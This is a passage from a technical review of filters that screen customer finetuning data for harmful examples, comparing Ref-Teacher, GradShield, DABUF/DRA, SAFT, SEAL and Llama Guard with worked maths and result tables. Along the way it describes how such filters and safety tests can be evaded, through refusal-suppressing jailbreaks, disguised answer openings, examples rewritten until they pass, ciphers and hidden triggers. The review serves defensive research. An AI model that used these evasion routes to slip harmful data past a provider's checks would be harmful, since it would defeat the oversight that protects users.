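The teacher makes almost no mistakes in any of the three families. However, its test prompts come from the same two datasets as its training prompts, so it may have partly learned to tell BeaverTails prompts from Alpaca prompts.

Ham and colleagues compare base and instruction-tuned models and conclude that safety training creates the ability to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. This looks right for Llama3-8B, but for Qwen2-7B the difference is only two points, and the base model catches more of the harmful prompts. The instruction-tuned Gemma2-9B still removes nearly 30% of harmless prompts, so a provider can't assume that every safety-trained model will make a good filter.

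A base model must separate prompts by something other than a learned tendency to refuse. When Ham and colleagues replaced Alpaca with GSM8K as the harmless data, the base Llama3-8B reached 97.7%, presumably because school mathematics problems look nothing like questions about crime. With SST2, a set of short film-review excerpts, it reached only 61.3%.

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, compared the direction before and after safety training in OLMo-3-7B, an open model with published versions from earlier stages of training. The base model's direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.155 with the refusal direction of the finished chat model. That is about twice the 95th percentile of a matched random comparison, so the base model had a faint precursor, but training after pretraining built most of the refusal direction. If Llama3-8B is similar,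 R in the base model and R in the instruction-tuned model are largely different features, even though Ham and colleagues compute them with the same formula.

### Choosing the threshold and the layer

Under Ham and colleagues' filter rule, harmful prompts slip through when the threshold τ is too high, because a lower threshold catches every prompt that a higher one does. They tested several values of τ, but in the first version of the paper they wrote the opposite, that a low threshold lets harmful prompts through.

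They also looked for the threshold that gave the highest accuracy when the harmless prompts came from each of three finetuning tasks. AG News is a set of news stories to sort by topic. The best thresholds are in brackets:

| Harmless data | Base (%) | Instruction-tuned (%) | Teacher (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 97.7 (−0.017) | 98.9 (0.035) | 99.5 (0.965) |
| SST2 | 61.3 (0.190) | 94.8 (0.095) | 100 (−0.920) |
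| AG News | 93.0 (0.032) | 99.9 (0.010) | 100 (−0.990) |

The teacher's best threshold varies from one end of the scale to the other across datasets, but this is mostly not a problem. On SST2, every harmless prompt scored −0.92 or less, while nearly all BeaverTails prompts scored above 0.97 in the earlier test, so almost any threshold between those values would work equally well. GSM8K and Alpaca are harder because their best thresholds are close to 1, which suggests that some harmless prompts also score high and that a lower threshold would remove them.

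The instruction-tuned model's best thresholds all lie between 0.01 and 0.1, but its similarities are probably bunched together, so a small error in τ could misclassify many prompts. A provider must set τ before seeing the customer's data. The main benefit of training a teacher may therefore be that the threshold no longer has to be exact, since the instruction-tuned model is nearly as accurate on GSM8K and AG News with the right threshold. For a later test on other datasets, Ham and colleagues set τ to 0, halfway between the two training targets.

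The best layer also varies between models. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found strong refusal signals in the early layers of Llama3 and Qwen2 chat models, but only in the later layers of Llama2. Anyone using a chat model as released has to find a layer where harmful and harmless prompts already separate. Ham and colleagues can choose the layer more freely because their loss creates the separation, though they still tuned the choice.

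### The teacher's second role: alignment distillation

Ham and colleagues finetune the customer's model directly from the pretrained base, without the usual safety training. Filtering can keep harmful examples out of its training data, but it can't teach the model to refuse, and customers' data rarely contains refusals. They therefore mix in safety examples and have the teacher supply the answers, a method they call alignment distillation. Distillation means training one model, the student, to imitate the output probabilities of another.

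Distillation trains the student to match the teacher's whole probability distribution over possible next tokens, which Ham and colleagues call a soft label, whereas ordinary finetuning uses a single correct token as the target at each step. For the first word of a refusal, the teacher might put 67% on "I", 24% on "Sorry" and 9% on "Unfortunately". The student is then trained to give all three words some probability, whereas an ordinary label would train it to predict only one.

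A temperature T controls how soft the labels are. The model divides its raw score for each token by T before converting the scores to probabilities. With T = 2, the probabilities in this example would flatten to about 51%, 30% and 19%.

The complete finetuning loss is

L = (1/N_user) Σ ωᵢ ℓ(xᵢ, yᵢ) + αT² · (1/N_align) Σ KL(teacher ‖ student)

In the sum over the user's data, ωᵢ is 0 if the filter drops example i and 1 otherwise, so a dropped example has no effect on training. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's and is 0 when they match. The weight α balances safety against the user's task. The factor T² is standard in distillation and makes up for the weaker training signal from softer labels.

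Ham and colleagues use as many safety examples as user examples, and take the safety examples from the data that trained the teacher. As written, the formula divides the user's part of the loss by the size of the original dataset, not by the number of examples left after filtering. If the filter drops half the data, the user's task has about half as much weight relative to the safety examples, unless the provider adjusts α.

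The method also works on a model that has already had safety training, but that earlier training brings no apparent benefit. At p = 0.1, starting from a safety-trained Llama3-8B gave a harmful score of 1.1 and a finetuning accuracy of 42.1%, compared with 0.5 and 49.0% when starting from the base model.

### Using a ready-made model as the teacher

Training a teacher for every base model takes work, and a provider may already have a guard or a safety-trained chat model. Ham and colleagues tried replacing the teacher with ready-made models. The finetuned model's harmful score was 7.4 with Llama Guard 3, compared with 0.5 with the trained teacher. The score with the trained teacher averaged 1.0 in another three runs at the same settings, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap.

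However, the comparison favours the trained teacher in two ways. The teacher was trained on BeaverTails, the source of the harmful user data and the test prompts, while Llama Guard 3 was not tuned on it. A guard is also poorly suited to the teacher's second role, because its developers trained it to write verdicts rather than refusals. Some of the difference may therefore have little to do with how well either model classifies prompts.

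An instruction-tuned chat model can at least write refusals. If it filtered 1,000 examples with p = 0.1 at the error rates for Llama3-8B-Instruct, and the harmless examples resembled Alpaca, it would miss about 5 of the 100 harmful examples and remove about 58 of the 900 harmless ones. The trained teacher would miss none or one and remove about 2. If the harmless examples were GSM8K problems, the instruction-tuned model would miss about 2 and remove about 4, which many providers might accept. These figures assume that the provider has found the right threshold.

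### Does the feature track harmfulness or refusal?

Ham and colleagues treat R as a sign of both harmfulness and refusal. The two usually occur together in a safety-trained model, but a model sometimes refuses a harmless request or complies with a harmful one. A filter that tracks refusal would repeat those mistakes.

Zhao and colleagues used such mistakes to separate harmfulness from refusal in three chat models: Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B and Qwen2-7B. A chat prompt is the user's request followed by a few template tokens that mark the end of the user's turn and the start of the model's. The researchers compared the activation at the last token of the request with that at the last template token.

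At the end of the request, prompts grouped by whether they were harmful, even when the model went on to answer a harmful prompt or refuse a harmless one. At the end of the template, they grouped by whether the model would refuse. The template tokens also seem to help produce the refusal. When Zhao and colleagues left them out, Llama3's refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 96.0% to 58.9%.

They then computed a difference of means at each position, which gave a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction. In Llama2 the cosine similarity between the two directions was only about 0.1. Adding either direction to Llama3's activations could make it refuse harmless requests, so that result alone did not show that the directions represented different things.

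To test that, they added a question to each request, asking the model to answer "Certainly" if the request could cause harm and "No" if it couldn't. For a harmless request, such as how to kill the lights in a room, the right answer is "No", which is also a typical refusal word. Adding the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". This is good evidence that the refusal direction mostly makes the model produce refusal words and does not change its assessment of the request.

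Ham and colleagues compute R at the last input token. In a chat model, that token is the end of the chat template, where Zhao and colleagues found that the model encodes refusal. A ready-made chat model used as a filter would therefore tend to keep the harmful prompts it is inclined to answer, which are the ones where its safety training is weakest.

Taking the activation at the end of the request might help. Zhao and colleagues used this approach to build a classifier called Latent Guard from 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples. It compares how close a prompt's activations are to the harmful and harmless averages, and averages that comparison over all layers. On harmful requests that Llama3 had accepted, it was right 59.3% of the time, against 37.3% for Llama Guard 3. On harmless requests that Llama3 had refused, it scored 78.5% against 50.0%. But with Qwen2, Llama Guard 3 did slightly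 better on accepted harmful requests and far better on harmful requests inside jailbreak templates (wording designed to get past a model's refusals), at 91.4% against 53.5%.

The harmfulness signal also persists after harmful finetuning. Zhao and colleagues finetuned a model on 50 to 400 harmful requests with compliant answers. The model began to comply with new harmful requests, but its harmfulness score for them barely changed. This fits the view that harmful finetuning removes a safeguard and leaves the model's knowledge intact.

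*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) supports the separation between recognizing harm and refusing, in a model that handles English and several Indian languages. The direction for harm was nearly at right angles to the change in activations that accompanies a refusal, with a cosine of at most 0.10 at every layer. Harmful and harmless prompts were easiest to tell apart around layer 9, while the refusal-related change was far larger at layer 18. The model detected harm about equally well across languages but refused unevenly, so a filter based on refusal could miss harmful uploads in languages where the model refuses less.

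Harm and refusal can have different directions in a model's activations and still be causally connected. Reblitz-Richardson swapped parts of OLMo-3's activations between matched requests and measured the effect on refusal. Refusal depended on a narrow harm signal and made little use of the model's broader representation of right and wrong, which its moral judgments did use. So in that model, refusal seems to result partly from detecting harm. The test used only 42 pairs of requests, and in a smaller comparison, refusal in Llama-3.1-8B did draw on broader moral content.

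It is harder to tell what R tracks in the trained teacher. Harmfulness, refusal and the source of the prompt always vary together in its training data, so the teacher could meet the separation loss's targets using any of them. Testing it on harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as the one about killing the lights, would help show which one R tracks.

Whether a filter relies on the refusal signal or the harmfulness signal also affects how easily a customer could evade it. Ham and colleagues acknowledge that an attack aimed at the refusal feature could defeat their method. Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks work in roughly this way, suppressing the refusal signal while the harmfulness signal often stays high. A filter that used the harmfulness signal would be harder to evade with those jailbreaks, though harmful requests phrased in persuasive language sometimes lowered that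 signal too.

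## How do filters score an example by its effect on the model?

Researchers use gradients or activations to estimate how training on an example would change the customer's model, because measuring the change directly would take too many training jobs. They would have to finetune the model with and without each example and compare the results, which means 1,001 jobs for a file of 1,000 examples. Guardrail classifiers and Ham and colleagues' teacher don't measure this effect.

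### Harm as the difference between two models

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GradShield*, define the harm of a training example x by leaving it out:

H*(x) = average safety after training without x − average safety after training with x

The averages are over random factors such as the order of the examples. If the model refuses 93% of harmful prompts when x is left out and 90% when x is included, H*(x) is 0.03. A positive value means that x does harm.

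This definition works poorly when a file contains many similar harmful examples. If 200 of them teach the model to comply, leaving out one makes almost no difference because the other 199 do the same damage, so each example scores close to zero. To avoid this, Hu and colleagues require that the model has not already learned from the harmful data, so they score every example on the original model, before any finetuning.

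To avoid the 1,001 training jobs, they look at what a single training step does. A step on x moves the weights by −η g(∇L(x)). Here ∇L(x) is the gradient of the loss on x, η is the learning rate (the size of the step), and g is any rescaling that the training algorithm applies to the gradient. If S is a safety score that changes smoothly with the weights, the step changes it by about

ΔS ≈ −η g(∇L(x)) · ∇S

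Training without x avoids this change, so

H*(x) ≈ −ΔS ≈ η g(∇L(x)) · ∇S

Hu and colleagues prove that the error is of order nη², where n is the number of training steps and η is the learning rate. Much of it comes from the steps after x, which start from slightly different weights depending on whether x was in the data. The proof assumes that the learning rate is small and constant and that the size of each step is limited.

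### A worked example

Suppose that a model has only two weights and that its safety score is S = 2w₁ + w₂, so that ∇S = (2, 1). The learning rate is 0.1 and g leaves gradients unchanged. A customer uploads three examples:

| Example | ∇L(x) | ∇L(x) · ∇S | Change in weights | Change in S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions for stealing a car | (3, −1) | 5 | (−0.3, 0.1) | −0.5 |
| Summary of a phone call | (1, −2) | 0 | (−0.1, 0.2) | 0 |
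| Refusal to write malware | (−2, −1) | −5 | (0.2, 0.1) | 0.5 |

Leaving out the car instructions would keep the safety score 0.5 higher, so the definition gives H* = 0.5, which equals 0.1 × 5. A positive dot product therefore means the example is harmful. The sign is easy to get wrong because ∇L(x) points towards a higher loss, while training moves the weights in the opposite direction.

The theorem still asks for an average over many safety prompts and over all the weights that the model passes through during finetuning. Hu and colleagues replace the first average with one harmful prompt and the second with the original weights, θ₀. They also drop η, which is the same for every example. The score that they actually compute is

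H(x) = g(∇L(x; θ₀)) · ∇S(θ₀)

A test of the first shortcut used 500 examples from five datasets, three harmful and two harmless. Each example received a score from each of ten harmful prompts, all taken from AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests. The scores from one prompt had a correlation of 0.92 with the average from the other nine, so the choice of prompt matters little, at least within AdvBench.

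The theorem gives less support to the second shortcut. In a separate test of harmful finetuning, Llama-3.1-8B's usual first word in answer to a harmful prompt changed from a refusal word to a compliant one within 10 to 15 steps, so gradients at θ₀ soon no longer describe the model being trained. The score can still work as a filter because the provider only needs it to rank examples correctly, but its size is a poor estimate of how much damage an example will do by the end of training.

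### "I" minus "Sure"

The usual measures of safety don't have useful gradients. Hu and colleagues' attack success rate, for example, counts the answers that contain none of a list of refusal phrases, and a tiny change in the weights usually leaves that count where it was. They therefore use a stand-in:

S = logit("I") − logit("Sure")

A logit is the raw score a model gives a token before converting scores to probabilities. Both logits are for the first token of the answer to a harmful prompt. Safety-trained models tend to begin a refusal with "I", as in "I cannot", and models that comply often begin with "Sure".

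Before harmful finetuning, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B began their responses to every harmful prompt in the test with "I", and Qwen2.5-7B did so for about 85%. After harmful finetuning, "Sure" replaced "I" almost completely in all three models. The stand-in began to fall at about the same time as the attack success rate began to rise. It also fell sharply after training on one harmful example but barely changed after training on one harmless example.

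A customer could try to evade the filter by starting every harmful answer with "I". Hu and colleagues tested this by adding "I can help with this" to the start of each one. Training on the data still raised the logit of "Sure", and the filter kept the attack success rate to 0.07, compared with 1.00 without a defence. A customer with a similar open model could compute the score and rewrite harmful examples until they passed, which would be a much harder test.

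The stand-in and the attack success rate both depend on refusal wording, so a filter built on the stand-in has an advantage when researchers evaluate it by attack success rate. Hu and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 rate how harmful each answer was from 1 to 5, and these ratings mostly rose and fell with the attack success rate.

### How GradShield sets its threshold

A provider cannot know in advance which scores are dangerous for a given customer's file. GradShield picks a threshold from the scores themselves, and only if the data has turned out to be a problem:

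1. The provider finetunes the model on all the data and tests its safety. If it passes, the customer gets this model and no filtering takes place.
2. If it fails, the provider computes H for every example.
3. The provider fits two descriptions to the scores, a single Gaussian (a bell curve) and a mixture of two Gaussians.
4. If the mixture fits much better, the scores probably come from a harmless group and a harmful one, and the threshold is the highest score in the lower group. Otherwise, the threshold is μ + 2σ, two standard deviations above the mean.
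5. The provider drops the examples above the threshold, finetunes the original model on the rest and tests it again.

If the new model is still unsafe, the provider refits the curves to the remaining examples and lowers the threshold. If it is safe but does the customer's task badly, the provider raises the threshold. Each attempt narrows the search range. After a fixed number of failed attempts, the provider rejects the job.

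The single-Gaussian rule can work only when harmful examples are fairly rare. Suppose that every harmless example scores 0 and every harmful one scores d. With a harmful ratio of p, the mean is pd and the standard deviation is d√(p(1 − p)), so the threshold is

d (p + 2√(p(1 − p)))

At p = 0.1, the threshold is 0.7d, which separates the groups. At p = 0.2 it reaches d, and at p = 0.3 it is about 1.2d, so the filter would remove nothing. Real scores are more spread out, but once harmful examples make up more than about a fifth of the file, the filter presumably has to rely on the mixture to separate the groups.

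Hu and colleagues tested the search on files of 1,000 examples. The harmless ones were dialogues with summaries, and the harmful ones were question-answer pairs from a dataset called LATharm. They finetuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with these attack success rates:

| Harmful ratio p | No filter | One round of filtering | Two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.01 | – |
| 0.3 | 0.98 | 0.02 | – |
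| 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.26 | 0.01 |
| 0.7 | 0.99 | 0.45 | 0.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.25 |

One round of filtering is enough when up to 30% of the data is harmful. At 50% and 70%, a second round removes almost all of the remaining effect, but at 90% the model still complies with a quarter of harmful prompts after two rounds. In these files, the harmful examples may differ enough that the mixture splits them into two groups, making the first threshold too high. The filter would then remove the worse group and keep the other, which a second fit could find.

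The quality of the summaries barely changed. Their word overlap with a reference summary was between 0.50 and 0.54 throughout the table, compared with 0.34 before finetuning. Even the file with only 100 summaries gave a score of 0.51, so this task needs little data, and the score would hardly change if a filter removed some harmless examples.

### What GradShield costs and assumes

GradShield scores each example with one backward pass, the computation that produces a gradient. Ordinary training adds up the gradients in a batch, but GradShield needs each example's gradient separately. Hu and colleagues recovered these from intermediate results and found that scoring took about as long as one epoch of finetuning (one pass through the data). They put the overhead at 25% for a four-epoch job.

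That figure leaves out the repeated finetuning. Suppose a tenth of the file is harmful and the filter removes exactly that tenth. The provider finetunes the first model for 4 epochs, uses the equivalent of 1 epoch for scoring, and finetunes the second model for the equivalent of 3.6. The total is 8.6 epochs instead of 4, not counting the safety tests. A second round adds another finetuning run.

A clean file adds almost no work, because the provider would finetune and test the model anyway. Hu and colleagues expect most files to be clean, and argue that an attacker who submits heavily contaminated data would pay for the additional runs. But whether the attacker pays depends on the provider's pricing, and Azure doesn't charge for failed jobs.

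A provider could skip the first run by filtering every file before training. It would then have to score clean files too, and the μ + 2σ rule would remove about 2% of the examples in a clean file, assuming the scores follow a bell curve.

GradShield also depends heavily on the safety test. Hu and colleagues assume that the test accurately measures the model's safety, and they exclude attacks designed to get past it, such as hidden triggers or harmful text in a cipher. If a damaged model passes, the provider never runs the filter. Even without such an attack, a damaged model could pass if the test covers only some kinds of harm, as Azure's does.

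The model that produces the gradients must also be safe. Hu and colleagues used checkpoints saved during finetuning to filter the same mix of harmful and harmless data. Checkpoints from finetuning on harmless data filtered well, but those from finetuning on harmful data soon stopped separating the two kinds of example, and new models trained on the data they filtered were highly harmful. A provider should therefore score the data with its own original model, especially when a customer wants to finetune a model that has already been finetuned.

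When the starting model is safe, the method seems to work on more than one model family. On files with about 9% harmful data, it cut the attack success rate from at least 0.96 to at most 0.01 in three Llama models and one Qwen model.

### Comparing examples with known unsafe ones

A filter can start from complete unsafe examples, rather than the two words to which GradShield reduces safety, and look for uploads that would push the model in the same direction. *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation* develops this idea using data attribution, which traces a model's behaviour back to the training examples responsible for it. The method is called denoised representation attribution (DRA) in the version presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, and DABUF in an earlier version.

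Let z be a known unsafe example, such as a harmful question with a compliant answer. A training step on x changes the loss on z by about

−η ∇L(z) · ∇L(x)

If the dot product is positive, training on x lowers the loss on z and makes the unsafe answer more likely. The provider ranks the uploaded examples by their similarity to a small set of such targets and removes those ranked highest. A high score means harm in both GradShield and DABUF, but GradShield's score is based on a fall in a safety score and DABUF's on a fall in the loss on an unsafe answer.

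A dot product grows with the length of an example's gradient, so a long gradient can outscore a better-aligned one. Suppose ∇L(z) = (2, 0). An example with gradient (3, −1) scores 6 and one with gradient (6, −12) scores 12, even though the first gradient's direction is much closer to that of ∇L(z). Cosine similarity ignores length and gives them 0.95 and 0.45. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for data attribution in language models, found cosine similarity more stable than dot products for finding unsafe data.

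For jailbreaks, DABUF uses Llama Guard 3 to find the target examples, which people then review. This makes DABUF a hybrid of a guardrail classifier and a model-guided filter. The guard's task is easier than screening the data alone, because it needs to find only a few clearly unsafe examples, and the similarity ranking can then find others that it missed. But if the guard misses a whole type of harm, the ranking has no target for it. A provider that already has a collection of unsafe examples could skip the guard.

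DRA addresses a problem with the targets. An unsafe answer contains some tokens that make it unsafe and many neutral ones, such as "the" or the words of a correct chemistry fact, that could also appear in a safe answer. If 4 of an answer's 40 tokens make it unsafe and all tokens count equally, nine tenths of its representation comes from neutral tokens. A harmless chemistry lesson might then look more similar to the target than a harmful answer on another subject. DRA reduces the contribution of neutral tokens in both the targets and the training examples before comparing their gradients or hidden states (activations). In its developers' tests, it found unsafe data better than moderation classifiers did.

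Finding unsafe examples is useful only if removing them makes the model safer. *DATE-LM* tested this by removing the 30 examples that a filter ranked as most unsafe and training again. Removing the examples chosen by LESS, which ranks them by gradient similarity, improved safety more than removing those chosen by the guardrail classifier WildGuard. This supports scoring examples by their effect, but *DATE-LM* reports the advantage for only one way of composing the training data, and 30 examples is a small number.

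### Using a direction as the target

An unsafe example used as a target has its own style and subject, so a filter may pick out uploads that resemble it only in wording. *Concept Influence* (2026) replaces the example with a direction in the model's activations that represents a concept. The direction can come from a probe (a small classifier trained on activations) or from a feature found by an interpretability tool. The filter then estimates how much training on x would strengthen the concept.

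This builds on influence functions, a classical statistical method for estimating how a model would change if one training example had more or less weight. Influence functions multiply the gradients by the inverse of a matrix of second derivatives. That matrix is far too large to compute for a language model, so researchers approximate it, and the compute required depends on the approximation. *DATE-LM*, for example, found DataInf markedly faster than EK-FAC. GradShield doesn't use the matrix at all.

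GradShield's safety score, logit("I") − logit("Sure"), also measures activation along a direction of this kind. A model computes each token's logit by multiplying its final activation by a fixed vector for that token, so subtracting the two logits measures the activation along the difference between their vectors. Hu and colleagues chose that direction by hand. A provider could instead try the refusal feature of Ham and colleagues or the harmfulness direction of Zhao and colleagues, which are in earlier layers and depend less on the choice of two words.

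*Concept Influence* tested its method on data that causes emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad example makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. With the same amount of compute, its concept-based method filtered out the responsible data better than ordinary influence functions did. Simpler methods that only compare vectors matched or outperformed ordinary influence functions and scaled much better.

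Xiao (2026) used a vector comparison of this sort on OLMo 2, an open model trained with direct preference optimisation that still complied with some harmful requests. Xiao built a probing vector from activations, ranked the training data by similarity to it, and retrained the model without 30,000 of the examples. The rate of harmful answers fell by 62%, to 2.9%. Switching the labels on the examples instead, so that training favoured the answer it had discouraged, lowered the rate to 1.7%. Removing a flagged example therefore isn't always the best option, although a customer might object to having preferences reversed.

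The two experiments suggest that a provider may not need to compute a gradient for every example to estimate its effect, as long as it has a good direction to compare activations with. However, neither experiment was an attack through a finetuning service.

### Looking for outliers in activations

An earlier filter, SAFT, has no target. Choi, Du and Li (2024), in *Safety-Aware Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, assume that harmful examples stand out from the rest of a customer's file. SAFT finds the direction in which the file's activations vary most and removes the examples whose activations lie far along it. It doesn't estimate the effect of training, so its score is more like the refusal feature's than GradShield's.

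SAFT takes an activation zᵢ for each example from one layer and subtracts the average over the file. It then uses singular value decomposition, a standard way of breaking a matrix into its main directions, to find the leading singular vector v₁. This is the unit vector that maximises

Σᵢ (zᵢ · v)²

The score of example i is sᵢ = (zᵢ · v₁)², and SAFT removes the example if sᵢ is above a threshold.

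Suppose four centred activations are (−1, 1), (−1, −1), (−1, 0) and (3, 0), and only the last is harmful. The squared coordinates add up to 12 along the first axis and 2 along the second, so v₁ = (1, 0). The three harmless examples each score 1, and the harmful one scores 9.

SAFT fails if the harmless examples vary more in some other respect. Suppose the first two activations were (−1, 3) and (−1, −3), perhaps because one is a long story and the other a line of code. The squares would add up to 18 along the second axis, so v₁ would be (0, 1). The story and the code would each score 9 and the harmful example would score 0, so SAFT would remove the two harmless examples and keep the harmful one.

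The rule can also fail when a large share of the examples is harmful. If that share is p and the two groups lie a distance d apart along v₁, centring puts the harmless group at −pd and the harmful group at (1 − p)d. The squared scores are p²d² and (1 − p)²d². At p = 0.25 the harmful examples score nine times as high, at p = 0.5 the scores are equal, and above that the harmless examples score higher. Choi and colleagues tested ratios from 0.1 to 0.3, where the rule can work.

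They used files of 3,000 question-answer pairs from BeaverTails and tuned the threshold and the number of singular vectors on 100 labelled examples. After finetuning Llama-2-7B-chat, they measured the percentage of its answers that BeaverTails' moderation model labelled harmful. They also removed the same number of examples at random for comparison:

| Harmful ratio p | No filter (%) | Random removal (%) | SAFT (%) |
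|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 35.2 | 32.8 | 27.6 |
| 0.15 | 37.3 | 35.1 | 27.8 |
| 0.20 | 39.4 | 37.6 | 29.1 |
| 0.25 | 39.9 | 37.9 | 28.8 |
| 0.30 | 40.9 | 37.5 | 29.6 |

The largest relative improvement was 27.8%, at p = 0.25. Removing examples at random also helped a little, probably because the model trained on less data, so that part of the gain doesn't come from detecting harm.

SAFT's detection was much weaker than this suggests. At p = 0.3, with one singular vector, its precision was 54% and its recall 59%. Its AUROC, the chance that a random harmful example scores higher than a random harmless one, was 0.69, compared with 0.5 for guessing. At these rates, if 900 of 3,000 examples were harmful, SAFT would remove about 530 harmful examples and 450 harmless ones, and about 18% of the remaining data would still be harmful.

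Yet the resulting model gave fewer harmful answers (29.6%) than one trained only on examples labelled harmless (32.0%). Choi and colleagues conclude that some examples labelled harmless still damage safety and that SAFT removes some of them. This is plausible because even the harmless pairs in BeaverTails answer provocative questions, so training on them could make the model less likely to refuse. However, the gap is small and the BeaverTails labels are noisy.

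Using only BeaverTails also makes detection harder than in Ham and colleagues' experiments, which take the harmless data from Alpaca. The largest source of variation in a BeaverTails file may well be something other than harm. Using more singular vectors didn't help, and the AUROC fell to 0.59 with 32. The middle layers worked best.

Choi and colleagues also asked the model directly whether each example would be harmful to use for finetuning. Its answers were worse than random choice at identifying harmful examples. At p = 0.25, filtering by them left 40.6% of the finetuned model's answers harmful, slightly more than with no filter. Vicuna-7B, another open model, rejected most of the file. The activations evidently contained information that the models did not use in their answers.

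In a final test, Choi and colleagues kept the threshold tuned on BeaverTails and filtered 3,000 conversations from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. The harmful rate fell from 18.7% to 14.8%, but removing data at random also lowered it to 16.3%. More than half of the improvement would therefore have come from using less data.

### Learning a weight for every example

SEAL, which Shen and colleagues introduced in 2024, does use gradients, but it learns how much each example should count. It solves two optimisation problems, one inside the other, an arrangement called bilevel optimisation:

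- The inner problem is to finetune the model on the customer's data, with each example's loss multiplied by a weight wᵢ.
- The outer problem is to choose the weights so that the finetuned model has the lowest possible loss on a separate set of safe examples.

The provider then finetunes on the examples with the highest weights.

This is closely related to GradShield's score. After one training step, increasing wᵢ changes the loss on the safe set by an amount proportional to

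−η ∇L_safe · ∇L(xᵢ)

If the two gradients point the same way, training on xᵢ also teaches the model to give safe answers, so SEAL raises the weight of xᵢ. The sign is the reverse of GradShield's because a good model has a high safety score but a low loss on safe examples. GradShield computes one dot product per example at the model's starting parameters. SEAL updates the example weights repeatedly as the model changes, which can account for how examples interact but requires much more computing.

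The extra work does not guarantee a better filter. When Hu and colleagues ran SEAL on a file with explicitly harmful examples, the attack success rate was 0.98, the same as with no defence. SEAL's result also depends on the share of ranked examples the provider keeps.

### Labels, access and computing time

These filters need different things from a provider:

| Filter | Labels or examples | Access to the model | Computing |
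|---|---|---|---|
| GradShield | One harmful prompt and a trusted safety test | Gradients of a safe model | About one epoch for scoring, plus repeated finetuning |
| DABUF and DRA | A small set of unsafe examples | Gradients or activations | One pass over the data, plus finding the targets |
| SAFT | 100 labelled examples for tuning | Activations | One forward pass over the data and a matrix decomposition |
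| SEAL | A set of safe examples | Gradients and weights | A separate training run to learn the weights |

Reading activations takes only a forward pass, in which the model processes the text without computing gradients. A forward and backward pass together take roughly three times as much compute, so SAFT's scoring should use about a third of the compute of a training epoch. A small guard may use even less if the customer is finetuning a much larger model, because the guard's compute does not grow with the size of that model.

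GradShield's labels are the easiest to obtain, but it relies on a safety test for much of what labels would otherwise do. Providers that already test every finished model, as OpenAI and Microsoft do, have such a test. GradShield also uses the test to decide when to stop filtering, whereas SAFT sets its threshold from labelled examples that may not resemble the customer's data.

All four filters need access that a provider has and its customers usually don't. A company that wants to clean its data before uploading it to finetune a closed model cannot compute that model's gradients or read its activations. It could run the filter on an open model instead, but an example may affect the two models differently. An open guard such as Llama Guard doesn't need access to the model being finetuned, so the company can run it on its own machines.

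## Which filters tell harmful prompts from harmless ones most accurately?

No filter is the most accurate on every test. The ranking depends on which labelled examples each filter was given beforehand and on what kind of harmless data is mixed with the harmful examples.

### Ref-Teacher against Llama Guard

In the 2026 revision of their paper, Ham and colleagues compared Ref-Teacher with a linear classifier, OpenAI's moderation model and a zero-shot Llama Guard 3. They took harmful prompts from five datasets, including BeaverTails and JailbreakBench. The harmless prompts always came from JailbreakBench, which pairs 100 harmful requests with 100 harmless ones on similar topics. The similar topics make the task harder than telling questions about crime from school mathematics.

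On BeaverTails, the teacher had an F1 of 93.4%, the linear classifier 83.5%, OpenAI's model 67.8% and Llama Guard 64.1%. On JailbreakBench's own harmful prompts, Llama Guard scored higher than the teacher, 88.7% to 79.8%.

The harmless prompts never change, so a filter with a fixed threshold has the same false positive rate in every test. Its F1 can differ between datasets only because it catches more or fewer of the harmful prompts. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, recall r and false positive rate f give

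F1 = 2r / (1 + r + f)

Recall cannot exceed 100%, so the teacher's score on BeaverTails is possible only if f is at most 14%. The same reasoning gives a range for each recall, assuming that every test was balanced:

| Filter | F1, BeaverTails (%) | F1, JailbreakBench (%) | Recall, BeaverTails (%) | Recall, JailbreakBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ref-Teacher | 93.4 | 79.8 | 88–100 | 66–76 |
| Llama Guard 3, zero-shot | 64.1 | 88.7 | 47–59 | 80–100 |

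The teacher is probably at the top of its ranges, because it caught 99.8% of BeaverTails prompts in the earlier test, which used a much higher threshold. If so, it misses about a quarter of JailbreakBench's harmful prompts and removes about one in seven of the harmless ones. It removed only 0.2% of harmless prompts when they came from Alpaca.

The BeaverTails result favours the teacher, which had learned from other BeaverTails prompts, while the guard was used zero-shot. Some of the guard's apparent misses may also come from the labels. BeaverTails labels question-answer pairs, so a question can end up in the harmful set because of its answer. A guard that reads only the question and compares it with a written list of harms could reasonably classify it as safe, whereas the teacher has learned to classify such questions as harmful.

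Ham and colleagues measured these F1 scores with the threshold τ set to 0, but they set it to 0.9 when they filtered the finetuning data behind their safety results. The higher threshold makes the filter less strict. At 0.9 the teacher would catch the same number of JailbreakBench's harmful prompts or fewer, but it might also remove fewer harmless ones.

### How much of the gap is training data?

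Ham and colleagues also tuned Llama Guard on the data they had used for the teacher. They say it then filtered about as accurately as the teacher, with figures in a supplement. If this holds for the BeaverTails comparison, tuning closes nearly all of the 29-point gap, and the teacher's advantage there comes mostly from its training data.

The linear classifier's result supports the same conclusion. It was presumably trained on the same labelled prompts, and it beat the zero-shot guard by 19 points despite being far simpler. If so, the teacher's remaining lead of about 10 points would come from training the model's activations to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, rather than just drawing a boundary through them.

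Testing the tuned guard on JailbreakBench, where the zero-shot guard was ahead, would be more informative, because tuning on BeaverTails could easily erase that lead. Karne (2026) found something similar in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* after tuning Qwen3Guard on 450 harmful requests from three benchmarks and a larger number of ordinary chat prompts. The guard got much better at catching new requests from the same benchmarks, but its average recall on 24 unseen benchmarks hardly changed, and it got worse on adversarial ones.

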